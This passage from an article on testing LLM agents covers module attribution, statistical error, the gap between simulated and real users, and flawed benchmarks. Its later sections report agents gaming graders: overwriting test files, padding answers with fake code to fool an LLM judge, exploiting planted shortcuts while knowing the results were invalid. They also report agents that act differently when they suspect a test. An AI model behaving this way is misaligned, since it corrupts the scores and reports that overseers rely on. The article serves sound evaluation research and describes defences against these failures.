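Take a simpler agent with two modules, one for planning and one for reacting to events. It scores 10 with neither upgraded, 30 with better planning, 20 with better reaction and 60 with both. There are only two orders:

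| Order | Gain from planning | Gain from reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Reaction first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Planning contributes 30 points and reaction 20, which together account for the whole rise from 10 to 60. Upgrading only planning would add 20 points and upgrading only reaction would add 10, leaving 20 points unexplained. Those 20 points appear only when the agent both plans and reacts well, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two modules.

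That split doesn't show whether the modules depend on each other. If the four scores had been 10, 40, 30 and 60, the contributions would also have been 30 and 20, although neither module would have depended on the other. A tester should therefore publish the score of every combination as well as the contributions.

The contributions also depend on the baseline, since a module looks more valuable when it replaces a very weak one. The number of combinations to test doubles with each added module, so four modules need 16 and ten would need 1,024.

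The method's main limitation for LLM agents is that it can measure the contributions only of parts that the harness keeps separate. In many agents, a single model call reads the new message, decides whether it matters, revises the plan and writes the next action, so these steps can't be swapped individually. Even in CapaBench, the "planning" module is a whole language model that must also read and write well. A high value for planning therefore shows that using a better model at that step helped, but not which of the model's abilities made the difference.

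### How many tasks, and how many runs?

Before explaining a difference between two scores, a tester should check that it isn't due to chance. Suppose an agent passes 40% of 160 independent tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind, is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 160) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The true rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 48%. Running each task three times produces 480 results, but they are not independent, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again.

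Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of error. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the square of the standard error is:

*σ*_b² / *n* + *σ*_w² / (*n* × *T*)

*σ*_b² measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, and *σ*_w² measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty that both contribute to the average score, while adding runs per task reduces only the contribution from *σ*_w². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks, *σ*_b² / (*σ*_b² + *σ*_w²).

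Suppose the ICC is 0.6 and the agent succeeds 40% of the time, so that *σ*_b² is 0.144 and *σ*_w² is 0.096. A tester who can afford 480 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 160 | 3 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 48 | 12.1 points |

The last option uses as much computation as the others and reveals very little about tasks outside the ten. Gaia2 has 160 scenarios per capability, normally with three runs of each. GPT-5 (high) scored 40.4% on Adaptability, and Froger and colleagues report an error of 2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives if all 480 runs count as independent. The error is probably larger for a claim about similar scenarios in general. If the claim is about only those 160 scenarios, their difficulty is fixed and the error would be smaller, about 1.4 points with the numbers above.

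Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC by running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, an older benchmark for AI assistants. The ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. About 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results on the hardest questions came from differences between runs, so a single run was a poor guide to which of them it could answer. Repeated runs are therefore worth doing when the tester wants to know how consistent an agent is. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question for easier questions and about 32 for the hardest.

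A reliable agent can still have a low ICC. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has an ICC of zero, because its pass rate doesn't vary between tasks. The researchers' advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises is therefore too strict.

More tasks are the best remedy for sampling error, but people have to write and check them. Gaia2's scenarios each went through several rounds of validation by independent annotators. A cheaper improvement is to compare two agents on the same tasks and look only at those where they differ. Suppose agent A passes 12 tasks that agent B fails, and B passes 4 that A fails. McNemar's test gives:

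(|12 − 4| − 1)² / (12 + 4) = 3.06

This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so A's lead of five percentage points on 160 tasks could easily be luck.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

Tests of initiative and social ability often rely on user simulators, and an unrealistic simulator can bias every score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

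The simulators made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at the start and rarely complained when something went wrong. The agent therefore had less need to ask questions or calm anyone down, the skills a test of social ability should measure. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as customers.

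People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grader. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that the grader marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it marked as passed. These figures show that passing the test is different from satisfying the customer. They are not error rates for the grader, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid.

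Simulators can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. The researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, so the agent may have failed some of the hardest tasks by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although only three tasks were in the 60% group.

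An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. With real people in the US, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with one simulated user can't reveal. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

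Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not work. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some habits became more realistic, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues expected four short tasks to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes, so 100 conversations would take about 15 to 17 hours. A test that follows a user for ten days would take far longer.

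### Faulty tasks and misleading names

Zhu and colleagues turned the lessons from such failures into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which requires valid tasks and valid outcome checks. A task is valid if any agent with the ability under test can solve it and no agent without that ability can. An outcome check is valid if passing it means the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed outcome checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

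Some flaws inflated scores. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files, even though they were in a password-protected archive. Other flaws lowered scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks. As a result, one agent scored 28 percentage points lower on the browser tasks.

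Newer benchmarks have similar problems. In an audit from November 2026, *Veritas* removed one piece of the correct solution to each of 106 programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that reviewing a benchmark once isn't enough, because tests that people have checked can still reject correct solutions.

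A tester can catch the crudest scoring faults by running three simple programs. One does nothing, one lists every possible answer, and one carries out the reference solution. The reference solution should always pass. The other two programs should fail, except that the one that does nothing should pass cases in which doing nothing is right. These checks take little effort but miss subtler faults. Expert review is the best remedy for those. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they reduced the overestimate of success by 33 percentage points. One grader had counted a timed attack as successful whenever the word "SLEEP" appeared in a log, even if the database had not run the command. A review like this needs specialists, and someone has to repeat it as websites and agents change.

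Even a test with perfect tasks and graders may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the property it is named after. Lassiter and Bent point out that researchers who disagree about what an agent is can test very different abilities under the same name. For example, "proactivity" in PROBE means finding a planted problem in documents. In ProactBench it means adding something useful to a reply, and in Proactivity-Gym it also involves timing and permission.

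A designer can defend a test by stating in advance what should change its score. A reactivity score should fall if the agent receives notifications late, but not if the emails are in a different font. Two tests of the same property should also rank agents similarly. Low correlation with other kinds of test is weaker evidence, because random scores would also have low correlation. ProactBench's Recovery scores correlate only moderately with standard tests of knowledge and coding, which suggests that they measure something else. People also preferred Recovery replies, which is better evidence that the scores reflect something useful. Doing these checks properly requires running the same agents on several benchmarks, which few researchers do.

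### Agents that game the score

An agent can also exploit a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent using rewards from Gaia2's verifier, it learned to fill its answers with strings that looked like complicated code. The answers contained no useful information, but the LLM judge inside the verifier accepted them. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

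*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents exploit shortcuts by planting them in machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, and often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Every task contained a shortcut, so the 57.1% figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tests, where they would first have to find one.

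But shortcuts are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026) described a system that uses coding agents to attack benchmarks. The system found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task. It could also repair some of the flaws, and on four benchmarks it reduced the share of tasks that an agent could cheat on from almost all to less than 10%.

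Fixing flaws before release is the best remedy, because it also protects scores that nobody will audit later. It takes computation and engineering time, and it can't fix a benchmark whose basic design is unsound. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes further by keeping the test data away from the agent, having a separate agent calculate the score and using a third to look for cheating.

Some cheating will still get through, so a tester also has to read the logs. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, LLM reviewers read every run and people checked each case of cheating. The reviewers judged agents by their actions, such as editing the program that collected their results, and didn't require a stated intention, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reduces the labour by planting shortcuts whose use a program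 can detect, but this catches only the kinds of cheating that the designers thought of.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it realises it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in Vending-Bench. This is a particular problem for tests of initiative, because an agent that suspects a test may search for hidden problems it would ignore in normal use. It may also ask permission more often than usual, which would make it look more careful than it is.

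ProactBench addresses part of the problem by showing the assistant only an ordinary conversation. This keeps the assistant from learning the scoring rules, but it could still notice that the user's messages seem artificial.

Searching an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without writing that down. A better method is to run the same tasks twice, once with the usual signs of a test, such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy inboxes, and once with as many of those signs as possible removed. If the agent takes more initiative in the first version, part of its score on that version is a response to being tested.

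This comparison doubles the number of runs, and realistic material is hard to produce. Real inboxes contain private information, and invented ones take a lot of work to make convincing. The tester also has to keep the tasks secret, or future models may learn them in training. But then other researchers can't check the tasks for mistakes.
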